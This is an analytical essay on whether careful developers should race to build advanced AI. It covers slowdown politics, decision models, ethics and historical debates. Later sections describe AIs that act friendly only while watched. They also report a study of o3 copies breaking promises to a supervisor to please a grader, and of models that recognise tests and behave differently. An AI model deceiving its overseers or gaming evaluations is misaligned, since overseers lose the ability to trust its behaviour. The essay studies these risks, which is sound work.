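Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, thinks that people who fear AI gave up on slowing it before they had looked into it. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists agreed to suspend some early experiments on recombinant DNA, and later to prohibit certain kinds. Few countries pursue genetically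 modifying humans, even though it might make them more competitive, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

Her examples also include technologies that developed slowly even though nobody was trying to stop them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

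These cases show that people don't always build whatever is profitable, but none is a close match for AI. A country that skips a vaccine trial does not fear that its enemies will conquer it with the vaccine, and the benefits of gene editing take a generation to appear. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison. Grace counts non-proliferation as an impressive success, and it has kept the number of nuclear powers far lower than it might have been. But it has not brought the number to zero, the standard Yudkowsky set for AI. If one rogue superintelligence is enough to kill everyone, a similar agreement on AI would only delay that outcome.

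Grace replies that such pessimists treat a temporary delay as no delay at all, and a rule that some projects would evade as worthless, though she admits she may be judging them unfairly. Her strongest complaint is that they apply a double standard, because they were willing to try to build a machine that could take over the world and turn it into a paradise, but thought it delusional to try to get large numbers of people to agree.

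Like Yudkowsky, Grace distrusts the word "we", but she draws the opposite conclusion from it. Americans who say "we can't slow down, because China won't" are, she says, planning only for America. If the United States really would slow down if it weren't for China, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both do so, and someone could tell the Chinese that. Not everyone needs to sign an agreement, either. People all over the world avoid eating sand because they know it would be bad for them. If advanced AI would probably kill its own makers, spreading good information might achieve much of what a treaty would.

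The comparison with sand works only if people think the danger is very high. According to Grace, the typical machine learning researcher in a survey put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5% to 10%. Plenty of people would take that risk for a cure for ageing, and on Bostrom's simplest model a person who cared only about life expectancy would accept a far higher one. Information about the danger will not be enough to stop them, though it might lead them to support slower development.

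Slowing AI development in one country could also slow it abroad. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that limits on American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and may steal American algorithms. But if American companies stopped for good, Chinese companies would eventually catch up.

Belief in a rival can also be mistaken. Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb feared that Nazi Germany would get one first, but the Germans were nowhere near building one. A commenter on a debate by Ben and Lawrence, in *Debate*, raises this case and says that he would still have joined the Manhattan Project, given what its scientists knew. That is a fair defence of their decision to start, but the example also gives anyone who joins a race out of fear a reason to keep checking whether the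 rival is close.

### Political limits in late 2026

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that public opposition to AI would most likely be a panic, and that hoping for a well-informed movement against it was close to fantasy. The 2026 campaign includes many of the people who build AI. Lifland and colleagues report that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. In September Amodei called for a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump dismissed the calls and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

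By early December American politicians had put forward several serious proposals, none of which was law.

| Proposal | Main limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; power to block releases and to limit how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | No Republican backer |
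| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent evaluation; power to block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Permanent ban on superintelligence; pause on advanced AI until a new department has set rules | Little chance of passing |
| California's recommendations | Emergency shutdown orders; a cap on AI that improves itself | Not yet before the legislature as a bill |

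*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of the three main bills in Congress. The act would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. It is also the only one of the three with support from both parties, though just one Republican member supports it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's bill to ban superintelligence goes further than any of them. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that it would carry prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations, and quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who support it. The bill also tries to address the objection that other countries would keep building superintelligence. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), it would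 direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop them.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than opposition. Podcast host Rob Wiblin cites evidence that AIs could be doing essentially all the work of developing their successors by the summer of 2027. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028, about a year too late. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin therefore puts more hope in California, where most of the leading companies are based and no president can veto a bill. On 18 November, the state's governor published recommendations that would have the state, not the companies, set the basic safety standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The governor's successor has promised to follow through.

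Limits that bind other countries are further off. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. The compact would be much less than the worldwide halt that MIRI wants, but seeking it would bring governments together to discuss AI in a year when some forecasters expect AI progress to speed up sharply.

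Public opinion favors restraint. Hashim and colleagues report a poll by their publication, *Transformer*, in which American voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown. Wiblin says that even before the year's incidents of AIs breaking out of test environments, about three-quarters of Californians wanted the government to require safety testing. But American voters cannot vote for a slowdown in China, and a poll does not measure how much they would give up to get one at home.

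### A campaign to halt AI

Such efforts do not need a high chance of success to compete with joining the race. In the base example, joining is worth 0.22 and staying out 0.20. Suppose the careful group stays out and campaigns for a halt, which it achieves with probability *h*. Safety research continues during the halt, and when careful people later build advanced AI, it turns out well 80% of the time. If the campaign fails, the rivals carry on as before, with a 20% chance that their AI turns out well.

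Campaigning: 0.80*h* + 0.20(1 − *h*) = 0.20 + 0.60*h*

This is greater than 0.22 when *h* is above about 3.3%. A campaign with a one-in-thirty chance of success is about as good as joining, because success is worth much more than the two points that joining gains.

The threshold rises if the assumptions are less kind to the campaign.

| Assumption changed | Chance of a halt needed to beat joining |
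|---|---|
| None | 3.3% |
| AI after the halt turns out well only 50% of the time | 6.7% |
| A failed campaign lowers the rivals' chance of success to 15% | 10.8% |
| A failed campaign lowers it to 10% | 17.1% |
| The careful project has an even chance of winning the race | 20.8% |

Yudkowsky's fear that a ban would backfire therefore matters a great deal. In his 2001 illustration, the attempt to escape all risk had a 5% chance of working, which would be enough to justify a campaign in the base example. But he also supposed that a failed attempt would leave a 90% risk of catastrophe. On that assumption, a campaign with a 5% chance of success is worth only 0.135, and joining is clearly better. Whether failed campaigns make things that much worse is an open question. A campaign that falls short of a halt may still win safety tests or a slower pace, which would make the rivals less dangerous.

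A careful project might also build AI while asking governments to restrain everyone. If a campaign from outside the industry has a 10% chance of success, it is worth 0.26. A project that both joins the race and campaigns does equally well if its campaign has about a 7% chance. So the choice depends on how much building AI weakens the case for stopping it. A leading company knows the technology and can get a hearing from legislators. But it also has an obvious interest in the rules, and Trump easily used that against the companies in September. Sanders's office complained that companies which promise to stop if things become too dangerous have taken no meaningful steps to back up that promise.

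These figures make MIRI's turn from building a friendly AI to campaigning for a halt less surprising. Greater pessimism about AI would be enough to explain it, even if Yudkowsky had become no more hopeful about politics. The title of his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes no exception for careful developers. Suppose a careful project's AI has a 2% chance of turning out well and a rival's has a 1% chance, with no race effect. Joining is then worth 0.012 and staying out 0.010. A campaign needs only about a 0.25% chance of success to beat joining, so even someone who thought a treaty almost hopeless could reasonably prefer to work for one. A developer who still gives careful projects a 50% chance of success has less reason to follow MIRI's example.

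### "If I don't, someone else will"

Suppose that a halt is hopeless and that joining the race has a slightly better expected outcome than staying out. Some people would still say it is wrong to build something that may kill everyone, even if others would build it anyway.

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in his essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He observed that most people are reluctant to take the argument seriously when they consider particular cases. But he thought it very difficult to refute, especially for anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences, because the consequences are the same if someone else would otherwise do exactly the same thing.

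Often, though, an action that seems to make no difference makes a small one. Glover imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes a whole bowl, each plainly leaves someone hungry. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, nobody can notice the loss that any one bandit causes, yet all the villagers still go hungry. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. Similarly, if twenty developers each bring dangerous AI eighteen days closer, each can call its own effect negligible, but together they leave the world with nearly a year less for safety research.

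The principle doesn't help where replacement is complete. If a developer closed and all its staff and customers moved to a rival, its closure might cause no delay. But replacement is seldom complete, since some researchers would leave the field and some investors would be scared off.

The excuse is also available to everyone. *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), the notes for a Pomona College philosophy course, discusses the danger that people would use such arguments to rationalise terrible behaviour, and the suggestion that those who accept the arguments should keep them secret. An AI company cannot keep its reason for existing secret from its rivals, and each company can truthfully say that the others will go on without it. Ben, who was assigned to defend work at AI companies in the debate with Lawrence, suggested that opponents of an organisation should supply less than 5% of its resources.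 He argued that if half the Nazis had been opponents of Nazism who joined to moderate it, joining would obviously have been the wrong decision.

Arms dealers have long used the same excuse. Christensen's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* mentions an allegation that Prince Charles once defended his appearance at a Dubai arms fair by saying that if Britain did not sell arms, someone else would. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* replies that such sales often do leave the victims worse off than they would otherwise have been. A careful AI company might likewise leave people worse off, without meaning to, if its good reputation led governments to think that the whole industry was safe.

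Bernard Williams, another British philosopher, raised a different objection in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). His character Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. As a guest's privilege, their captain offers to let Jim shoot one captive himself and to free the rest. If Jim refuses, the soldiers will shoot all twenty. Williams thought that Jim should probably accept, but he denied that this was obvious. A theory based only on the number of deaths leaves out the fact that Jim would be the one to kill. Williams held that each person is specially responsible for what he does himself, rather than for what others do because he refuses.

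The build-first argument requires more of the careful project than the captain asks of Jim. In the base example, joining lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 78%. But the careful project wins 20% of the time and fails in half of those cases, so its own AI has a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe. Jim can save nineteen people by killing one who would have died anyway, whereas the careful project accepts that 10% chance of killing everybody to make everybody's death two percentage points less likely. Someone who counts only outcomes will still join, but someone who agrees with Williams may reasonably ask for a much larger reduction in risk.

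George, another of Williams's characters, is in a position closer to an AI researcher's. He is an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons. He can take a job developing them, and if he declines, it will go to a man who would pursue the work with more zeal. Williams thought George would be right to refuse. In one respect, George has less reason to take the job than a careful developer has to build an AI, because he would only do the work slowly, whereas the developer hopes to produce something good.

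In Astral Codex Ten's *What Deontological Bars?*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes about AI safety, looks for a moral rule that would settle the matter. He describes a Twitter poll about whether to become a concentration camp guard if you expected to be only 90% as brutal as the average guard. Most people feel that a moral rule forbids taking the job. But a rule to act as everyone ought to act would also require Ukraine to disband its army, since the world would be better if every country did. Alexander's best attempt at a rule is that you should not do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the rule has already broken down and following it would mean certain defeat by those who don't. He concludes that supporting the most responsible AI company breaks no such rule, because so many people already work for AI companies, but he admits that the same reasoning would excuse the guard.

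*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander, argues that a deontological bar binds only people who believe their work is likely to cause great harm. An engineer who sincerely thinks the danger is tiny may be wrong about the facts but does not break the rule. This is a reasonable defence of many people in the industry, but not of those who rely on the build-first argument, who join because they think advanced AI might kill everyone.

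Careful developers can still compare themselves to a surgeon, who does no wrong by attempting an operation that he knows may kill a patient who has consented to it. Humanity has not consented to their project. They also have more options than Jim, who has to choose between the two that the captain gives him. They can refuse to build, tell the public why, and help those who are trying to stop the other developers.

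## Whether care produces a benevolent AI or one that only looks benevolent

In the base example, which uses invented numbers, a careful project that wins has a 50% chance of producing an AI that turns out well, compared with 20% for a rival. The argument for building first holds only if the careful project's chance is considerably higher than the rival's. A project that acts on the argument also needs a way to tell, before it launches its AI, whether it has succeeded.

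### Not graded on a curve

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky reviewed his earlier arguments for going ahead at full speed. He had claimed to account for the risk of a fundamental mistake, and had found reasons to tolerate it. He later realised that a good argument for taking a risk doesn't reduce it. He was "not being graded on a curve", so even the best available project could kill everyone.

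The formula for joining the race does grade on a curve. In the base example, the careful project's entry cuts its rivals' chance of success by a quarter, from 20% to 15%. If that proportion and the project's 20% chance of winning stay the same, joining is better whenever *s* is more than twice *r*, however small both of them are. Dividing all three chances of success by ten gives:

Joining: 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.015 = 0.022

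Staying out: 0.020

This project is two and a half times as safe as its rivals, so by this argument it should join the race. If it does, the result is a catastrophe 97.8% of the time.

Yudkowsky concluded that he should have refused to proceed until he positively knew it was safe. He compared proceeding without that knowledge to stepping on ground that may hide a landmine. People can offer many clever reasons for taking the step, he wrote, but the reasons seem much less clever after a mine explodes. His rule sets a minimum for *s*, whatever rivals are doing.

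Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments that anyone who followed the rule would lose the race. He expected that making AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful AI, and that people who worked on friendliness without a concrete design would miss important things. Another commenter replied that there is no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner.

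Whether Yudkowsky or Legg is right depends on how likely an unready project is to turn out well. Suppose a project waits until its AI is 95% likely to turn out well, has only a 1% chance of finishing first, and puts no pressure on its rivals in the meantime. In the base example, waiting then gives a 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.20, or about 0.21, chance of a good outcome, slightly less than the 0.22 from racing. If unready projects are a tenth as likely to turn out well, waiting gives about 0.029 and racing 0.022. Yudkowsky's rule is therefore a good one for people who think an unready project is nearly hopeless, but someone who gives it an even chance has some reason to side with Legg.

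Yudkowsky also noticed that AI researchers could imagine a headline announcing that somebody else had solved the problem first, but not a mistake of their own that killed six billion people. "Other projects will beat you" therefore seemed to them a decisive reason not to delay for safety, and he admitted that he used to say such things himself. The rivals may still be real, but a developer's fear of losing to them is a poor guide to how dangerous its own AI is.

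### A bet without feedback

In 2012 Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute. In his first objection, reposted on LessWrong as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, he supposes that the Institute has built a superintelligence and has a formal argument that the machine's goals are friendly, and that a hundred brilliant and experienced people have checked the argument. Even then, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%.

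Karnofsky borrowed part of his reasoning from Wei Dai, who had compared proofs of friendliness with proofs in cryptography. Even after decades of practice, cryptographers sometimes prove that a scheme is secure and then find that the proof contains a mistake or relies on a faulty definition of security. Karnofsky added that even if the proof captured the programmers' values perfectly, those values might be catastrophic. Or the AI might have sound goals but a mistaken picture of the world, and the mistake might show only after the AI had made large changes to its surroundings.

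Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his figure, but one could reach it by multiplying probabilities. If five things have to go right and each has a 60% chance, all five go right only about 8% of the time. That is probably too pessimistic, because a team good enough to get one right is more likely to get the others right too. Karnofsky's main reason was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them, and the Institute proposed to risk the world on a theory it had never tested.

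The Institute agreed with much of this. Muehlhauser, its executive director at the time, accepted that even the most dedicated team might fail, but thought not trying was worse, because an unfriendly AI would then be almost certain. He was again judging the team's chances relative to the alternative. That is a good reason to do the research, but a weaker reason to launch the resulting AI.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) responded to Karnofsky's 90% estimate. He had never thought that a proof would guarantee safety. He considered disaster certain without a proof that an AI's goals would survive its rewriting of itself, and thought the AI might work if there were one. Most of the safety would have to come from proving the right thing, since most goals that look plausible at first would kill people even if they were perfectly stable. But he did not see how Karnofsky could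 know in advance that a hundred brilliant people would miss something, since human wishes, though complicated, are not infinitely so. He said he would be pretty relaxed about the result if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and faced no penalty for wrong guesses.

This was a fair challenge to Karnofsky's confidence, but humanity doesn't have the two hundred years or the free guesses. Yudkowsky's position was also awkward, because in 2008 he had complained about would-be AI builders who asked how he could be so sure they wouldn't win the lottery. He saw the danger of using ignorance in the same way himself, so he offered the finite complexity of the brain as positive evidence. The evidence suggests that the problem has a solution, but it is a much weaker guide to whether a particular team will find it before launch.

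Karnofsky preferred what he called a tool, a program that works out a plan and displays it, as Google Maps displays a route, and leaves people to decide whether to follow it. People could inspect its plans, adjust the program and try again. Yudkowsky replied that a tool needs much the same internal machinery as an AI that acts. He borrowed a commenter's example of a patient who asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The program answers, with great confidence, that the patient will soon die, and the patient commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. The program predicted accurately and did what it was asked, and a reader might even have found its answer admirably frank.

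Others doubted that anyone could usefully prepare for machines that nobody yet knew how to build. In a call published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who valued the Institute's work, compared that work to defusing a bomb. Amodei, who was also on the call, ten years before Anthropic was founded, thought the most likely possibility was that the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI would not apply to what happened. He said there might be no bomb, or the actions people associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off.

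### The "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had been the Institute's director of research in name, thought its position far too gloomy. In a 2010 essay carried by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he attacked what he called the Scary Idea: that anyone who builds advanced AI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably wipe out the human race. He said he had at least skimmed everything that Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear argument for it, so he put one together himself:

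1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into having little respect for them.
3. An AI that reaches a certain level will probably improve itself very fast, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AI was provably friendly to begin with, the result will probably be a machine that does not respect people's right to exist.

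Goertzel accepted that the conclusion would follow if the steps were true. He found the first step reasonably plausible but the others poorly supported. He thought human values, which have changed a great deal over the centuries, were fairly robust. He expected AI to progress gradually towards the point where it could improve itself quickly, and a machine obviously as clever as a clever person to arrive before then. He had no strong sense of how likely the last step was.

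Goertzel is partly right to complain that the Institute had shown only that something terrible was possible, not that it was likely. The first step is also weaker than it looks, because developers do not pick minds at random but train AIs on human writing and keep the versions they like. But Goertzel's doubts do not show that building one is safe, and someone who cannot estimate the chance of killing everybody has a reason to find out more before going ahead.

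To find out, Goertzel proposed that researchers build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, study their ethics as well as their abilities, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to go on, pause, or build an AI "nanny" to watch over everyone. He doubted that anyone could prove the safety of an AI efficient enough to run on real computers, partly because such a machine would have to be somewhat unpredictable. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Agar (2016) distinguished unsolved problems that people can reasonably expect to solve from those they have no reasonable expectation of solving. Goertzel's experiments might show which kind of problem friendliness is.

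Goertzel and Karnofsky disagreed about how dangerous a careless AI would be, but both positions weaken the build-first argument. The gain from replacing a careless winner with a careful one is *w*(*s* − *r*), which is 0.06 in the base example. If Karnofsky is right and *s* is below 0.10, the gain is less than 0.02 even if a careless AI would certainly turn out badly. If Goertzel's optimism is justified and a careless AI would turn out well 80% of the time, even a perfect project gains only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is no more than the loss from the race effect in the base example. The argument is strongest if carelessness usually leads to disaster and care usually prevents it, which neither man believed.

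Goertzel wanted to build AI anyway, because he expected it to cure diseases and help people through the dangers of other technologies. When a commenter compared building an unproven AI to committing the Holocaust, he replied that avoiding AI because of speculative fears would amount to "killing my grandma".

### Knowing what people value

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought that machines could learn what people value. His *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006), part of a mailing-list exchange with Yudkowsky, defended training an AI through examples and rewards. Yudkowsky thought the difficulty he had raised applied to both methods, and Hibbard replied that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated any general problem. AI companies now rely on these methods.

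In a 2012 discussion with Muehlhauser, Hibbard developed the point by comparing values to language. Linguists spent generations writing down the rules of language, but computers that followed those rules handled language badly. Programs that learned from large amounts of real speech and writing did better. Hibbard expected the same of values, which people also follow without being able to state them. He argued that a machine clever enough to threaten humanity could also learn what humanity cares about.

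Language models have largely proved Hibbard right that machines can learn what people value. They can explain what most people would find objectionable about a plan, including one to fill the solar system with computers. The Institute had not denied that this was possible. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested in 2010 that an AI might learn human values by watching people, asking them questions and scanning their brains. But as Muehlhauser told Hibbard, a machine that can learn what people value need not be motivated to act on it. It could also use that knowledge to deceive them, as a confidence trickster does.

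Hibbard replied that every reasonable person would rate human extinction as the worst possible outcome, so an AI that combined people's values would avoid it. Muehlhauser objected that some people think there are fates worse than death, and that some philosophers would accept extinction as a way to end suffering. Hibbard was more worried that AIs would learn the values of their rich and powerful owners and dominate everyone else on the owners' behalf.

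### Whether intelligence brings kindness

If cleverer machines were naturally kinder, carelessness would not matter much. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, considered three ways greater intelligence might lead to kindness. An AI might treat people well because doing so served its other goals, it might have a lasting disposition to be kind, or it might come to value people's welfare for its own sake. They judged each either insufficient or unlikely to occur unless designers prepared for it.

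*Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) summarises a talk in which Fox traced the first kind of benevolence to other people's power to monitor, punish and reward. Employees may behave well because their manager can see what they do, but people may be unable to watch or punish a superintelligence.

The prospect of trade might restrain an AI that no longer feared punishment. In the comments on *Ben Goertzel* (2010), a LessWrong post about the "Scary Idea", one participant argued that it would be stupid for an AI to destroy humanity, because it would give up endless profitable trades for a small immediate gain. Others appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by trading with people who are worse. For example, a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still benefits from leaving the typing to him.

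Critics pointed out in reply that comparative advantage shows only that trading with someone is better than ignoring them. It assumes that neither party can turn the other into something more useful. If a superintelligence could make better workers out of the matter in human bodies, or out of the land and energy that people use, it would gain less by trading with people. It might also use more resources dealing with such slow partners than doing the work alone.

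In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, the philosopher Dung argues that understanding morality would not necessarily make a superintelligence good. He argues that a system with final goals that were bad for humanity would usually keep them even if it were capable of moral judgement. He gives tentative reasons to expect the same of a superintelligence made by methods like today's, especially reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding the behaviour its developers want.

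### What a good test result is worth

A careful project would test its AI before launch. But, as the Institute's 2010 statement described, an AI with other aims has a reason to behave well until it is powerful. Its good behaviour would be Fox's first kind of benevolence, and might end when people could no longer enforce it.

Suppose a project has a 50% chance of making a friendly AI, a 40% chance of making one with obvious faults, and a 10% chance of making one that only acts friendly. Suppose also that a test catches nine out of ten of the AIs with obvious faults and none of those that only act friendly.

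| Kind of AI | Chance before the test | Chance of passing | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 50% | 100% | 78% |
| Visibly faulty | 40% | 10% | 6% |
| Acting friendly | 10% | 100% | 16% |

The test is worth running because a pass raises the chance that the AI is friendly from 50% to 78%, though it also raises the chance that the AI is acting. Further tests of the same kind would remove the remaining faulty AIs, but the chance that the AI is friendly could never rise above 83%, because the test cannot distinguish the 50 friendly AIs in every hundred attempts from the 10 actors. How much a project can learn from good behaviour therefore depends on how often its methods produce actors, and until recently nobody had data on that.

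### Training that teaches an AI to please its grader

During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores what the AI does. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, an AI that serves the developers and an AI that pursues high scores will behave identically. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish the two by changing what models believe about the grader and checking whether their behaviour changes too.

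Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied several stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of the model at each stage and trained each copy further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished at any cost. The researchers used documents because a model might disbelieve an odd claim in its instructions or recognise it as part of a test.

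Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, though it could complete its coding task only with that tool. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise. Each figure comes from about 300 trials.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
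| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

One late copy of the model kept its promise 91% of the time, and someone who saw only that copy might have called it honest. Another copy, which differed only in the documents it had read, broke the same promise nearly 90% of the time. Both mostly did what they believed the grader would reward, even when they believed that OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

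The promise test involves moral language, which the documents might have affected in other ways, so the researchers also tested matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in computer code. They set the grader's supposed preferences against those of users and OpenAI's leaders, and against a fictional European law. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model followed the grader's preferences more often as training went on, while its choices between the other three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets but smaller and less certain in the other two, and Højmark and colleagues do not know why.

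They tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular authority. The method mostly identified the right authority, but it did less well with a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The effect also varies between models. After training that rewarded cheating on tests, the average shift towards the grader's preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

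The experiment does not show whether these models pursue high scores for their own sake or to protect some other aim, as the patient deceivers that the Institute feared would. A model that pursues scores for their own sake has no plan to seize power, but it may be unreliable when nobody is grading it. Both kinds of model resemble Fox's employee who works for the manager's approval. More training may not fix either kind, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets full marks, leaving the training nothing to correct.

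The most important limit on these results is that no developer would release such a model without further work. The experiment shows what training for ability can do by itself, but not how much of the tendency would survive careful safety training. However, Højmark and colleagues cite earlier research in which safety training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

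### Whether safety work helps

Developers have some ways to reduce such faults. Højmark and colleagues cite research in which training that rewarded cheating also made models misbehave in other situations. A technique called inoculation prompting partly prevents this by changing the training instructions so that the behaviour the grader rewards is closer to what the developers have asked for. Models trained this way can still pick up unwanted behaviour.

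Even a partial remedy is an example of the feedback that Karnofsky said the Institute's plan lacked. As long as people can still test and replace an AI, they can measure a fault, try to correct it and measure again. Goertzel hoped that a theory of AI ethics would develop in roughly this way.

However, the second measurement may mislead them if the AI recognises it as a test. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that did so. When users' preferences conflicted with the grader's, OpenAI's gpt-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code in the style users wanted. Another model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples do not show how common it is.

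A model that can tell when it is being tested may misbehave rarely in tests but often in real use. Suppose it recognises 95% of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 60% of the rest. It would misbehave in only 3% of tests overall, but in 60% of real cases if it behaved there as it does in the tests it fails to recognise.

An AI that suspects it is being tested may still do what it would have done anyway, as an honest employee does when an auditor visits. But models do not always put such suspicions into words. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of the internal activity of its model Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of awareness of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the instructions nor the model mentioned grading.

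These results do not settle whether Karnofsky's 90% was too high. Developers can find faults in present AIs and partly correct some of them, but this would be harder with a superintelligence. An AI that behaves well because it expects someone to grade it would be safe only while people could grade it competently, and the build-first argument concerns a machine that may become too capable for them to do so. For such a machine, *s* depends on why it behaves well, which ordinary tests of behaviour do not reveal.

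Methods that look for an AI's reasons could help a careful project a great deal. In the earlier example, ordinary tests could not raise the chance that the AI was friendly above 83%, however many the project ran. Suppose the project adds a test that changes what the AI believes about its graders, like the one Højmark and colleagues devised, and that this catches four out of five actors. Two actors would then remain for every 50 friendly AIs, so an AI that passed every test would have about a 96% chance of being friendly. But 48 of every 100 attempts would fail, and the project would have to scrap or rebuild those machines, perhaps after spending billions of dollars and with a rival only months behind.

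## Whether a careful project makes its rivals less careful

A careful project that scraps an AI because it failed a safety test gives its rivals time to catch up. The rivals face similar decisions about their own machines, and they may skip a test because the careful project is close behind them. In the formula for joining the race, this effect is the difference between *r*, a rival's chance of success without the careful project, and *r′*, the rival's chance with it. The base example used an illustrative difference of five percentage points. The real difference depends a great deal on how much time being careful takes.

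### How much care slows a project down

In 2001, Yudkowsky forecast that making an AI friendly would take at most a tenth as much programming as the rest of the AI. This implied that a race would give developers little reason to skip this work. If the rest took five years, skipping it would save at most six months.

He pictured the intelligence needed to build an AI as a line that falls as computers get faster, and the best projects of the day as a row of peaks below it. The first AI arrives when the line touches the highest peak. If the line fell far enough, many of the people able to build an AI would be unable to work out friendliness for themselves. Safety might then depend on how many of them had learned and accepted someone else's theory of friendliness.

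His remark that humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred applies only to the extreme case in which developers breed AIs instead of designing them. Humanity then survives only if every project behaves well, because one that cheats will win. If each has a 5% chance of cheating, the chance that none does is about 60% with ten projects and 0.6% with a hundred. In one respect, present methods are closer to this case than to his main forecast, because developers train AIs with enormous computing power instead of designing their minds by hand.

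Shane Legg argued in 2008 that a project which solved friendliness first would lose the race, basing this on the opposite estimate of how long the work would take. In a later comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he added that Yudkowsky's group was small and attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. If somebody was going to build a superintelligent machine, Legg preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would.

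Vladimir Nesov, the commenter who saw no point in reaching a bad outcome sooner, would still accept a small chance of a good one. He wrote that a plan known to have a 1% chance of success is a friendly design, though perhaps not a very good one, and should be used when doom is otherwise 99.9% probable. A project that leaves out the work on friendliness has no such plan. Legg could have accepted this reasoning, but he and Nesov disagreed about whether a hurried project would have any real chance of success.

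A commenter called Yvain suggested studying friendliness for as long as you are confident you could still beat your competitors. This is sensible advice for one project, but if two projects follow it, how long each can keep studying depends on when the other plans to stop. Carl Shulman, in the same discussion, accepted that it can be right to cut precautions to beat a more reckless rival, but warned that the argument goes wrong when people apply it with a bias. Five years later he helped work out what happens when every team reasons this way.

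### A model of the race

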